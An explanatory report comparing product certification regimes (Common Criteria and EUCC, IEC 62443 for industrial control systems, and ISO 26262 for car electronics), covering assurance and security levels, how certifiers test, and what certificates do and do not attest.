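The best-known estimate of the effort a complete proof takes comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its developers estimate that they spent roughly 20 person-years proving properties of the code as well as the design. AI models can now write proofs about software, which could reduce that effort considerably.

An evaluator could accept such a proof without trusting the AI model that wrote it, because a separate program can check each step. Somebody still has to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters. For example, a model might prove that no input up to a set size can crash a program with a memory error. That would be valuable, but larger inputs might still crash the program, and it could leak a key without crashing.

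A proof like this would not earn an EAL7 certificate by itself, because EAL7 requires a formal account of how the whole product enforces its security policy. If AI can write that account too, the top levels could become affordable for products other than chips. Most of the remaining cost would come from checking that the mathematics describes the real product and from the testing and attacks that EAL7 requires regardless of any proof.

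### Graded levels or exact conformance

The United States no longer grades products by EAL. Under its rule of exact conformance, a firewall's Security Target must contain the requirements in the Protection Profile and no others, with choices only where the profile offers them. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a laboratory's guide to the latest version of the standard, calls this approach specification-based and the older one attack-based. Under the attack-based approach, the vendor normally uses an EAL and may add requirements to those in a profile or, in some cases, meet the profile in an equivalent way.

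Exact conformance makes certificates comparable. All firewalls certified to the same version of a profile have met the same core requirements, and their laboratories have run the same prescribed tests. A vendor cannot justify leaving out a required function or make up for it with a higher EAL. If the profile requires the firewall to store its own logs and the firewall has nowhere to put them, the vendor has to change the product or give up the claim.

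But a profile for a whole category has to suit every product in it. Patel observes that the prescribed tests therefore favour capabilities that all the products share, and that they check requirements one at a time, so they can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. The vulnerability analysis assumes an attacker with basic attack potential, meaning limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, but firewalls that guard government networks attract far more capable attackers.

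Supporters of graded levels can point to smartcards. A thief who steals a bank card can take it to a laboratory and measure its power consumption or fire a laser at the chip. No fixed list of tests can anticipate every attack, so it makes sense to pay skilled evaluators to attack the card and score how hard it was. But the result depends on those evaluators, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. Deep evaluation can also miss flaws. Researchers found a serious cryptographic weakness, ROCA, in chips certified at high levels.

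Anderson and Fuloria make a related complaint about Common Criteria as a whole. They argue that the higher levels of the Orange Book involved rigorous penetration testing, whereas the author of a Protection Profile can emphasise the vendor's development process instead. Their complaint applies to both approaches, because either can use a weak profile.

Exact conformance seems better for comparing two firewalls but poor for finding out whether a skilled attacker could break into either. A buyer who needs to know that would have to pay for further testing, which Patel recommends.

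### Recognition across borders

More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept certain certificates from one another, so a vendor does not always need a separate evaluation in each country. According to *Recognition of CC certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, members recognise certificates based on a collaborative Protection Profile, one that an international group has developed, provided that the evaluation used it strictly as intended. For other products, they recognise only assurance requirements up to EAL2 and those on fixing flaws.

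If the firewall's vendor obtains an EAL4 certificate in Japan, for example, an agency in Canada has to recognise only the EAL2 part of it, though it may choose to trust the rest. The present rules date from September 2014. The previous arrangement, from 2000, extended recognition to EAL4.

The lower cap favours the American approach, because a vendor gains nothing abroad from a deeper evaluation unless a foreign buyer asks for one. The cap also makes sense because two laboratories should agree when they run the same list of tests, whereas the score for a difficult attack depends on who carried it out. A government may be reluctant to rely on another country's experts for that score.

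The standard now covers both approaches. The foreword to Common Criteria (2022), usually called CC:2022, describes it as the first major revision since 2017. This version incorporates exact conformance, adds a part on how to write detailed evaluation activities, and keeps the EALs. Different parts of a product can also now have different assurance requirements, so a vendor could have the component that stores keys examined more deeply than the rest. ISO/IEC (2025), the final draft of a new edition of the part of the standard that defines the EALs, still goes up to EAL7.

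### The European Union's scheme

The EU has built its own scheme, EUCC, on the same attack-based approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* sets out the rules. Certification is voluntary, but a vendor that wants a certificate cannot assess its own product. The certification body must verify that the laboratory's technical report agrees with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. A certificate normally lasts at most five years.

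EUCC has two assurance levels, which differ only in the AVA_VAN grade they require. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. "High" covers a wide range, since both the firewall with the 14-point flaw and a chip that withstands every attack below 25 points could qualify. A buyer would do better to look at the AVA_VAN grade, which must appear next to the level on the official label that vendors may put on their products.

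The firewall could not easily go beyond AVA_VAN.3 in any case. The regulation reserves grades 4 and 5 mainly for two groups of products for which Europe has agreed detailed methods: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals. Each group has its own guidance on scoring attacks. To reach these grades, other products need a specially listed profile or an exception from the national authority.

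To issue certificates at the "high" assurance level, a certifier needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority as well as accreditation. The authority must interview the certifier's staff and review at least one pilot certification, and it examines laboratories in the same way. Both government agencies and private firms can qualify. According to *One Year of EUCC*, published by atsec, atsec's certification body is authorised up to AVA_VAN.4 and has approved two atsec laboratories to work with it once they are accredited and authorised. The certifier and the laboratory would then belong to the same group, which makes the certifier's review look less independent than a government agency's.

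EUCC began operating on 27 February 2025. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI issued the first two certificates six weeks later, one for a Thales smartcard used in tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. National schemes in the EU could keep issuing certificates under their old rules for another year. Since the start of March 2026, EUCC has been the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition within the EU.

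*EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, the official register of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, listed 112 certificates in 2026. Most are for chips, smartcards and the software that runs on them. The others include smart meter gateways, Nokia network equipment, Hikvision cameras and Cisco data centre switches. Under the December 2025 amendment, ENISA must also publish each certificate's Security Target, with an English version, so that buyers across the EU can see what the vendor claimed.

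## IEC 62443: security levels for industrial control systems

A Common Criteria certificate covers one product. IEC 62443 also applies to the engineers who install the product, the firms that maintain it and the company that runs the plant, because the series defines an industrial control system as including people and procedures as well as hardware and software. For example, even a flawless password check on a pump controller gives little protection if the operators tape the password to the cabinet.

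In the IEC 62443 series, the asset owner is the company that runs the plant, service providers install and maintain the control system, and the product supplier makes the equipment. According to ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide*, one organisation can have several of these roles. For example, many suppliers also install and maintain the systems they sell. An asset owner can delegate tasks to other firms but remains accountable for the plant's security.

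Six parts of the series matter most for certification. The table shows which of them the two main schemes cover.

| Part | Applies to | Subject | Main schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owners | Policies and procedures for running a plant securely | ISASecure, as part of its plant programme |
| 2-4 | Integration and maintenance firms | Security of the services they provide | IECEE; ISASecure only as part of its plant programme |
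| 3-2 | Asset owners and integrators | Assessing risk and dividing a plant into zones | ISASecure, as part of its plant programme |
| 3-3 | Complete control systems | Technical security features | ISASecure and IECEE |
| 4-1 | Product suppliers | How they develop and maintain products | ISASecure and IECEE |
| 4-2 | Components, such as controllers and network switches | Technical security features | ISASecure and IECEE |

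A certificate for one part of IEC 62443 is not evidence of compliance with the others. Schneider Electric's *IEC-62443-2-4 certification* (2026) announces a certificate for two service businesses that account for about 90% of the company's service representatives. The certificate covers how those people work, and a customer would need separate certificates for the equipment they install or repair.

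### Seven kinds of protection and four kinds of attacker

The technical requirements fall under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements.

| Foundational requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establish who or what is connecting |
| Use control | Let users do only what their job requires |
| System integrity | Prevent or detect tampering with software, settings and messages |
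| Data confidentiality | Keep sensitive information from outsiders |
| Restricted data flow | Limit which parts of the network can communicate |
| Timely response to events | Record security events and alert people who can act on them |
| Resource availability | Keep essential functions working during an attack or overload |

Each heading contains specific requirements, and many have enhancements that make them stricter. The Security Level (SL) determines which requirements and enhancements apply. Part 3-3 defines the four levels by the attacker the protections are meant to resist.

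| Level | Type of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Part 3-3's requirement for identifying and authenticating human users becomes stricter at each level. At SL1, the system must authenticate everybody who logs in, but a whole shift can share one account. At SL2, each person needs a separate identity, so the plant can find out who stopped a pump. SL3 adds multifactor authentication, such as a password and a code from a token, for anyone who connects over an untrusted network. SL4 requires multifactor authentication for all users, including operators in the control room.

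Unlike a higher EAL in Common Criteria, a higher SL therefore adds security features. But it doesn't require anyone with an SL3 attacker's skills to attack the product and fail. An SL3 certificate is evidence that a controller has the features the standard's committee thought necessary against such an attacker. The official definition of a security level suggests more than this, calling it a "measure of confidence" that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended.

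### Why a zone can fall short of its target

The series defines three types of security level. The target level (SL-T) is the protection the owner wants for part of a plant. The capability level (SL-C) is the protection a product can provide without additional security measures if it is configured correctly. The achieved level (SL-A) is the protection the plant actually has in operation.

Suppose a water company is planning the security of a treatment plant. Part 3-2 of the standard (IEC, 2020) requires it to divide the control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. The company must separate the control system from the office network, and safety equipment from other equipment. The standard also recommends separating wireless devices, devices that connect through outside networks, and those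 that connect only temporarily, such as a contractor's laptop.

The company then assesses the risk to each zone. It can choose its own method, so two companies with similar plants may set different targets. This company sets a target of SL2 for the zone containing its pump controllers.

A target can be a single number or, as IEC describes it, a list of seven levels, one for each foundational requirement. The company might accept level 1 for confidentiality, because pump speeds need little secrecy, and set level 2 for the other six.

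It now buys a controller with a certificate for SL2 capability. The controller can give each engineer a separate account, but the engineers may keep sharing one because it saves time at shift changes. An older controller in the same zone may not support separate accounts at all. The new controller might also be incompatible with the server that manages accounts for the rest of the zone, even if both products meet the requirement on their own. In each case the controller's certificate is accurate, but the zone has not reached SL2.

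Instead of replacing the old controller, the company could lock it in a cabinet and make engineers connect through a gateway that checks their individual accounts. The series calls this a compensating countermeasure and accepts it as a way to reach a security level. Few existing plants could meet the standard without this option, because they keep equipment for many years.

One product can also provide a security function that others lack. For example, several controllers with too little memory for their security logs can send the logs to a storage device elsewhere in the zone. A zone can therefore reach its target security level even if some of its products could not be certified at that level. Having every product certified at that level does not guarantee that the zone will reach its target.

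### Maturity levels

Security levels describe technical protection, so the series uses separate maturity levels (ML) to grade processes such as how a supplier develops software or how a plant manages its accounts. These are also numbered from 1 to 4. At ML1, people improvise, often without written procedures. At ML2, the organisation has documented procedures but may not yet have followed all of them. At ML3, it can show that it follows them consistently, and at ML4 it also measures the results and improves the procedures.

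The two scales are easy to confuse because companies often advertise them together. Phoenix Contact, a German maker of industrial electronics, has ML3 certificates to part 4-1 for seven of its business units, according to its user site, PLCnext Community. Its PLCnext controller received an SL2 certificate to part 4-2 in 2021. The ML3 rating measures how consistently the units follow their development procedures and does not indicate whether the controller could resist an SL3 attacker.

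### What ISASecure's certifiers test

A supplier that wants an ISASecure certificate for a product also needs one for its development process. This certificate, called Security Development Lifecycle Assurance (SDLA), is based on part 4-1 and does not grade the maturity of the process. The certifier reviews the supplier's written procedures, from design to security updates, and checks a selection of records to see whether its engineers followed them.

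A supplier may not have some of the records yet when it first applies. If it shows it is ready to carry out the procedures, it can get a 12-month certificate and supply the missing records during that time. A full SDLA certificate lasts three years. For example, exida (2025) certified the development process of SEL, a US maker of equipment for electricity grids, until 1 December 2028.

The product certificate for a controller is Component Security Assurance (CSA). The certifier reviews the controller's development records and assesses whether the controller has the features that part 4-2 requires at the chosen level. The certifier also scans all the controller's network interfaces with Nessus, a commercial tool that looks for known vulnerabilities.

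Certifiers also used to test how products handled malformed messages, a technique called fuzz testing, and heavy network traffic. ISASecure removed these tests from certification in August 2019, according to the revision history in its *CSA-100 Certification scheme* (2019). Part 4-1 had made them the supplier's responsibility, so the certifier now inspects the supplier's records of the tests. This avoids duplicate work, but the certifier relies on the supplier for the tests most likely to reveal unknown flaws, since a scan like the one with Nessus looks only for known ones.

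It is less clear who does the penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break into a product. ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications*, a promotional article, lists "independent penetration testing" as a step of CSA. But ISASecure's *IEC 62443 CSA Certification* lists a scan for known vulnerabilities among the programme's elements, and no penetration test. Both could be right if the certifier reviews a penetration test that someone else carried out. A buyer who cares about this should ask who did the test and how long they spent on it.

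System Security Assurance (SSA) covers a complete control system from a single supplier. The certifier assesses each security zone in the system against part 3-3 and runs the scan from inside the zone. The result applies only to the arrangement the certifier examined. Emerson warns customers of its DeltaV control system that to match the certified design they must use certain components and avoid others. One input/output card, for example, must be version 2. A plant that adds new DeltaV equipment to an old installation may therefore have a system the certificate does not cover.

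CSA and SSA certificates apply to a stated version of a product, and a significant upgrade needs a new certification. ISASecure has a separate programme, ICSA, for industrial devices that connect to the internet, with two tiers based on SL2 and SL4. ICSA also includes an audit of how the supplier maintains the product. ISASecure says this audit typically takes place after one year and then every three years. A supplier that routinely ignored reports of flaws would have trouble passing it.

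### IECEE and certifiers' own programmes

Under the IECEE scheme, the applicant has more control over what the laboratory assesses. SGS Fimko's *Certificate of Conformity* (2025), issued to the Taiwanese security company TXOne Networks for its development process, attests conformity only "as it relates to the claims declared by the Applicant". For each area of part 4-1, it lists how many requirements TXOne passed, how many the laboratory considered not applicable, and the total. TXOne passed all 47. If some requirements had not applied, the certificate would have shown only how many, and a buyer would have needed the test report to find out which.

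ISASecure's *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Pathways* summarises a webinar held in May 2026. One panellist, who had worked with both schemes, said that IECEE customers can exclude requirements, whereas ISASecure insists on all those that apply at the target level. Another said that IECEE evaluations vary greatly between laboratories. ISASecure co-hosted the webinar and competes with IECEE, so its summary is not neutral. The wording of TXOne's certificate supports the claim about excluding requirements, but there seems to be no independent evidence that evaluations vary between laboratories.

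A certifier can also issue certificates under its own rules. Phoenix Contact (2025) announced that TÜV Rheinland had certified a family of its network switches to part 4-2 at SL2. The switches are not on ISASecure's list of certified components, although TÜV Rheinland also certifies for ISASecure. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the certifier's name which rules it applied.

The table compares the three routes.

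| | ISASecure | IECEE | Certifier's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test specification | ISASecure's members, including suppliers, plant owners and certifiers | IECEE working groups write the rules and the report form | The certifier |
| Is accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 compulsory? | Yes | No, according to ISASecure; IECEE audits the bodies that belong to it | No, though the certifier may have it |
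| Which requirements the assessor checks | All that apply at the chosen level | Those within the scope that the applicant declares | Depends on the certifier |
| How long the certificate lasts | Three years for a development process; tied to a version for a product | TXOne's has no expiry date | Depends on the certifier |

IEC published a common evaluation method for service providers in 2024 and one for components in 2025. IEC designed the component method assuming that the supplier already follows part 4-1. Assessors choose their own tools for vulnerability and penetration testing, so two laboratories could apply the method correctly and still differ greatly in how thoroughly they search for flaws.

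### How many products have certificates

ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components* had 97 entries in September 2026. Of these, 66 were at level 1, 26 at level 2, five at level 3 and none at level 4. ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-3-3 Certified Systems* lists seven systems, all at level 1.

About two thirds of the components, and all the systems, are therefore certified only for protection against casual or accidental misuse. The water company could find a certified controller for its SL2 zone, but not a complete certified system at that level. Suppliers may stop at level 1 because the higher levels are difficult or because few buyers ask for them, but the lists don't show which. Only five component entries date from 2026, but four of them are at level 2 or 3.

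There are fewer than 97 different products, since eight entries are for versions of one Honeywell controller, the C300. The levels are also not fully comparable, because the scheme had three levels instead of four until October 2018, and 37 of the entries are for certificates under those older versions.

IECEE does not seem to publish a separate count for IEC 62443. IEC (2026) reports that IECEE issued 134,387 certificates in 2025, but these cover all kinds of electrical equipment. In 2022 Bureau Veritas, a large testing company, said it had issued more than half of all IECEE certificates to IEC 62443. If so, a buyer's confidence in the scheme depended heavily on one firm's work.

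### Certifying a plant in operation

In 2026 ISASecure introduced Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA), a programme for plants themselves, either in operation or ready to start. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, the ISA subsidiary that runs ISASecure, sets out the rules in *ISASecure inspection and certification schemes* (2026). Evaluators check the owner's policies against part 2-1, its risk assessment against part 3-2, its service providers against part 2-4 and its control system against part 3-3.

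At the water plant, an evaluator would first check whether the pump zone can give each engineer a separate account. The controller's certificate would help show this, although ACSSA does not require certified products. The evaluator would then check whether the company has set up the accounts and its engineers use them. If the zone could not support separate accounts, the company could still pass by showing that it has adequate compensating measures or that the risk does not justify separate accounts.

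The owner can choose an inspection or a certification, and both use the same evaluation method. An inspection produces a report on individual requirements, with no overall pass or fail. To be certified, a plant must meet the requirements of parts 2-1 and 3-2 at ML3, so it must have written procedures that its staff follow. The certificate lasts for a fixed period, during which the certifier carries out surveillance.

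To prepare for either, the owner should have an up-to-date inventory of its equipment, documented zones with risk assessments and target levels, a list of its service providers and a programme for managing incidents, according to the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner* (2026).

The independence rules are stricter for certification bodies than for inspection bodies. An inspection body may advise a plant and later inspect it if different people do each job. A certification body may not sell related consultancy, but it typically does a gap analysis for the owner before the formal evaluation, so it must take care not to recommend remedies.

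The owner also decides which systems to submit. If the water company uses a public cloud service to monitor its pumps, the current version of ACSSA excludes the service, and the evaluator checks only whether the company has considered the threats from the connection. The company also sets the target levels, based on its own risk assessment. Two certified waterworks could therefore have quite different protection, one with its pumps at SL1 and the other at SL3. An insurer comparing them would need to see the scope and target levels of each, but ISASecure publishes a plant's certificate only if the owner asks it to.

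Some certifiers offer owners a narrower assessment. TÜV NORD's *Cybersecurity Management for Industrial Automation and Control Systems (IACS)* describes certification to part 2-1 alone, with a two-stage audit followed by monitoring and recertification. This certification covers the owner's security programme, whereas ACSSA also assesses each zone against the technical requirements of part 3-3.

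## ISO 26262: safety assessment of car electronics without compulsory certification

A supplier can follow all of ISO 26262 and sell its product without a certificate, whereas IEC 62443 and Common Criteria certificates must come from an outside certifier. For the most safety-critical work, ISO 26262 requires an assessment by somebody independent of the developers, but that person may work for the same company.

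ISO 26262 covers systems such as electric power steering. When the driver turns the wheel, a motor adds force, and a small computer called the control unit sets how much. A short circuit or a programming error could make the motor steer the car by itself. The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, but it leaves "unreasonable" open to interpretation. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road safety regulator, suggests that a precise definition would improve such standards.

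The definition covers only malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing in it is broken. A camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a lorry in low sun therefore falls under another standard, ISO 21448. For this reason, *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety as "looking inwards".

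### Grading a steering fault

Engineers grade each hazard early in development, before they design protections against it. They use three scales to rate each situation in which the fault could occur.

| Factor | What the engineers estimate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the fault could hurt people | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
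| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous | E0: incredibly rarely | E4: with high probability |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

A fault that applies full steering at motorway speed could send the car into a barrier or another vehicle, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because fast driving takes up more than a tenth of average driving time. Controllability is C3 because the driver has almost no time to react and may not be strong enough to overcome the motor. Together, these ratings give ASIL D, the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level. *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (Ito, 2016) reports that the steering manufacturer JTEKT reached the same three ratings for its own product.

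The standard gives the grades in a lookup table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result as long as none of them is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

If the car had a weaker motor, the engineers might judge that drivers could normally hold the wheel against it. Controllability would then become C2, the total would drop to 9 and the grade would fall to ASIL C. The severity of the crash and the time spent on motorways would not change, so the lower grade would depend entirely on the engineers' judgement about drivers.

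If the fault receives different grades in different situations, the engineers use the highest. They then write a safety goal with that grade, for example that the steering must never turn the wheels without a command. All the requirements they derive from the goal, down to individual circuits and pieces of code, start with the same grade.

Van Eikema Hommes shows how far low exposure and controllability ratings can reduce a grade. Adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a distance from the car ahead. On a tight motorway exit, the radar may not work well enough for the system to slow the car safely, and the car could hit the one in front. Severity is S3, but exposure is only E2, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 for controllability. The resulting grade is QM, so a potentially fatal hazard does not count as safety-critical in this situation. She notes that other situations might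 still raise the overall grade.

She objects to the evidence for the ratings. To find out how people react to a fault, a company would have to test a large enough sample of drivers with the actual design, which usually doesn't exist yet when the engineers choose the grade. She recommends using severity alone if there are no valid statistics, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. In an earlier presentation, *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard, "Road Vehicles"*, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) also warned that carmakers and suppliers could grade the same component differently.

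Ekkehard Helmig, a German lawyer, makes a similar complaint in an article for the conference organiser IQPC. The standard assumes a representative driver who isn't tired, has average experience and obeys the traffic rules. Helmig says such assumptions are inevitably subjective and that later reviews can neither confirm nor refute them.

If the grade depended on severity alone, nearly every serious steering or braking fault would get the top grade, and the grades would no longer help engineers decide where to concentrate their effort. But two of the three numbers that set the grade are often estimates, and lowering either by one can save a supplier a good deal of work.

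### What ASIL D adds

A higher grade requires more protection against two kinds of fault. Systematic faults, such as programming errors, are present in every copy of the product. Random hardware faults, such as a transistor burning out, affect individual units.

The standard lists development methods to guard against systematic faults and states how strongly it recommends each at each grade. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the first edition's list for handling software errors. Graceful degradation, in which the software gives up less important functions to protect the essential ones, is highly recommended at ASIL C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software channels do the same job, is recommended at C and highly recommended at D. A company may leave out a highly recommended method if it gives a reason.

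For random hardware faults, the standard sets numerical targets. They do not apply at ASIL A, and at ASIL B they are only recommendations.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric: share of the hardware failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal by itself | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric: share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault occurs | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
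| Overall rate at which random failures violate the safety goal | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

One FIT, or failure in time, is one failure in a billion hours of operation. The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT is thus one violation of the safety goal in 100 million hours. The chipmaker Renesas uses a clock monitor, a circuit that checks a chip's timing, to illustrate a latent fault. If the monitor breaks, nothing happens at first, but if the clock later goes wrong, nothing will detect it.

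A design has to meet all these targets, and meeting one does not guarantee the others. Suppose the steering's safety-related parts have a combined failure rate of 2,000 FIT. If 99% of that is harmless or covered by protective circuits, the design meets the first target, but the remaining 20 FIT is twice the overall limit of 10 FIT. The supplier would need better parts or better fault detection. If it buys a finished control unit that accounts for 3 FIT, as in an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), it has 7 FIT left for the sensors and other hardware.

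If a million cars each ran for 5,000 hours, steering systems exactly at the ASIL D limit would violate their safety goal about 50 times in total. The supplier calculates this rate instead of observing it. Ito describes how JTEKT's engineers estimate a failure rate for each component from its type, size and temperature, and then allow for the share of failures that the protective circuits detect.

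The calculation also leaves out software errors, which have no comparable failure rate. According to Van Eikema Hommes, most software-related accidents result from missing or mistaken requirements rather than coding errors.

Engineers can also lower the grade of individual parts by splitting a requirement between them, a method called ASIL decomposition. In the steering, one processor might calculate the motor's force while a second cuts the power if the result is implausible. If each can prevent unintended steering without the other, the supplier may develop both to ASIL B instead of one to ASIL D. The hardware targets for the steering as a whole stay at ASIL D.

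Decomposition requires the two parts to be independent. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains that no single event may make both parts fail, and neither part may make the other fail, in a way that violates the safety goal. Two processors that share a power supply might not qualify. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends decomposing requirements as early as possible, preferably when engineers first assign them to parts of the system.

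### Who has to check the work

ISO 26262 calls its independent checks confirmation measures. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series for electronic parking brake engineers, distinguishes the three types.

| Confirmation measure | What it examines | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | Important documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety plan | Whether each document meets the standard's requirements |
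| Functional safety audit | The development process | Whether the team carried out the activities it planned and the standard requires |
| Functional safety assessment | The product's safety measures, together with the results of the reviews and audits | Whether the product achieves functional safety |

For the steering system, a confirmation review might check whether the hazard analysis considered motorway driving. An audit might check whether the team recorded and tested its changes to the software. The assessment would determine whether the second processor can cut the power before the car leaves its lane. The company has to plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out as the work proceeds and finish it before releasing the product for production. On a simple project, it can combine the review, audit and assessment.

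The standard also grades how independent the person who carries out a measure must be.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I0 | The company should carry out the measure and, if it does, must use someone other than the person who did the work |
| I1 | The company must carry out the measure, using a different person |
| I2 | That person must also come from another team and report to a different direct superior |
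| I3 | That person must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

Higher ASILs generally require more independence. The functional safety assessment of an ASIL D steering system requires I3, the strictest grade. I3 allows the assessor to come from "another department or organisation", so the supplier can use its own staff. A central safety department would qualify if it had its own budget and managers who did not answer to the people responsible for releasing the steering. Helmig likewise writes that a company must ensure the independence of its safety managers and assessors whether they are employees, freelancers or outside consultants.

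Certifiers do not always make this clear. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety in Automotive* correctly explains that above a certain grade the assessor must be organisationally independent of the development department. But *Functional Safety of Automotive Components*, a page from the company's Italian business, says the same requirement means calling in "an external testing institute". A supplier who read only the second page might think it had to buy an outside assessment, which TÜV Rheinland sells. That page does state that applying the standard is not mandatory and describes TÜV Rheinland's product assessments as voluntary.

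### What a voluntary certificate attests

Suppliers can get a certificate from firms such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, SGS-TÜV Saar and exida. TÜV Rheinland usually starts with a pre-assessment to find weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix. The main assessment then follows development phase by phase and ends with a report and, if the product passes, a certificate. Carmakers may ask for a certificate in their contracts, but no central scheme owner decides what it must cover.

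| Subject of the certificate | What it attests | What the buyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A company's development process | The company has suitable procedures for functional safety | Whether the team followed them for this product |
| A chip | The chip and its development meet the requirements for a stated ASIL, under stated conditions | Whether the car's design meets those conditions |
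| A software tool | Engineers can rely on the tool for certain tasks | Whether they use the tested version in the way the certifier assumed |
| A component developed without a known vehicle | The component meets safety requirements that its supplier assumed | Whether those assumptions are true of the actual vehicle |

The standard calls a component developed without a specific car in mind a safety element out of context. Most certified chips are of this kind, because a chipmaker sells the same microcontroller for steering, brakes and airbags and cannot analyse the hazards of every car. The chipmaker therefore assumes a set of safety requirements and designs the chip to meet them. *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262 Compliant Automative Designs*, a conference presentation on verifying chips, advises suppliers to aim for the highest ASIL they expect customers to need, and notes that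 they must state the assumed requirements and the expected operating environment.

The steering supplier has to compare these assumptions with its own design. The chipmaker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes, that the supplier's software will run a self-test whenever the car starts, or that the temperature will stay within certain limits. The supplier also has to check timing, because a chip that takes up to 50 milliseconds to detect a fault is unsuitable if the steering becomes dangerous after 20.

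The assumptions are in the chip's safety manual, which may be more useful to the buyer than the certificate. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) considers whether aircraft makers could use the work that goes into car chips. It finds advantages in the manual's description of safety mechanisms, and in the way suppliers of compliant chips manage changes and lists of known defects. But the standard does not require the chipmaker to document how customers have used its chips in cars.

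Tool certificates also depend on context. Electronic Specifier's *Synopsys verification solution certified for ISO 26262 automotive functional safety* reports that SGS-TÜV Saar certified several Synopsys programs for finding errors in chip designs. Synopsys advertised the highest tool confidence level, TCL1. Under the standard, this level depends on whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or fail to detect one, and on how likely engineers are to notice the error. An engineer who relies on the tool alone may therefore need more evidence than one who also checks its results another way.

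Some certifiers also help companies meet the standard. TÜV NORD's *Functional Safety* offers to set up a client's safety organisation, analyse hazards and train engineers, as well as to assess and certify. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)* combines gap analysis and training with independent confirmation measures. ISO/IEC 17065 bars accredited certifiers from certifying products they helped design. But ISO 26262 doesn't require certifiers to be accredited, so a buyer should ask whether the certificate was issued under accreditation and whether the certifier also advised the supplier.

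### Type approval and self-certification

No government enforces ISO 26262 as such. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) contrasts this with aviation, where developers of electronic hardware must deal with a certification authority. The checks that governments make before a car goes on sale vary by market.

In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations through type approval, including the members of the EU, the UK and Japan, an authority must approve each new type of vehicle before it can be sold. A technical service, often a private testing firm, does much of the examination. Under UN Regulation 79, on steering, the manufacturer has to explain how an electronic system remains safe when something fails, and the technical service can simulate faults to check. Documents prepared for ISO 26262 are useful evidence, but the authority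 does not require an ISO 26262 certificate. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), companies adopt such industry standards voluntarily, in addition to obtaining vehicle approval.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, comes closer to compulsory certification of a process. The authority or its technical service first assesses how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity across development, production and use. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate of compliance that lasts up to three years. The authority then examines the risk assessment and protections for the vehicle type. The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers.

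UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself on certain roads and the driver doesn't have to watch the traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and checks its analysis of what happens when the system fails. The people who do this must be competent to assess against ISO 26262. The regulation therefore relies on the standard, but it doesn't require a commercial certificate.

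In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the design before sale, but it can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. The two federal standards on steering deal with injuries that the steering column could cause in a crash, and neither sets requirements for a control unit that might steer the car by itself.

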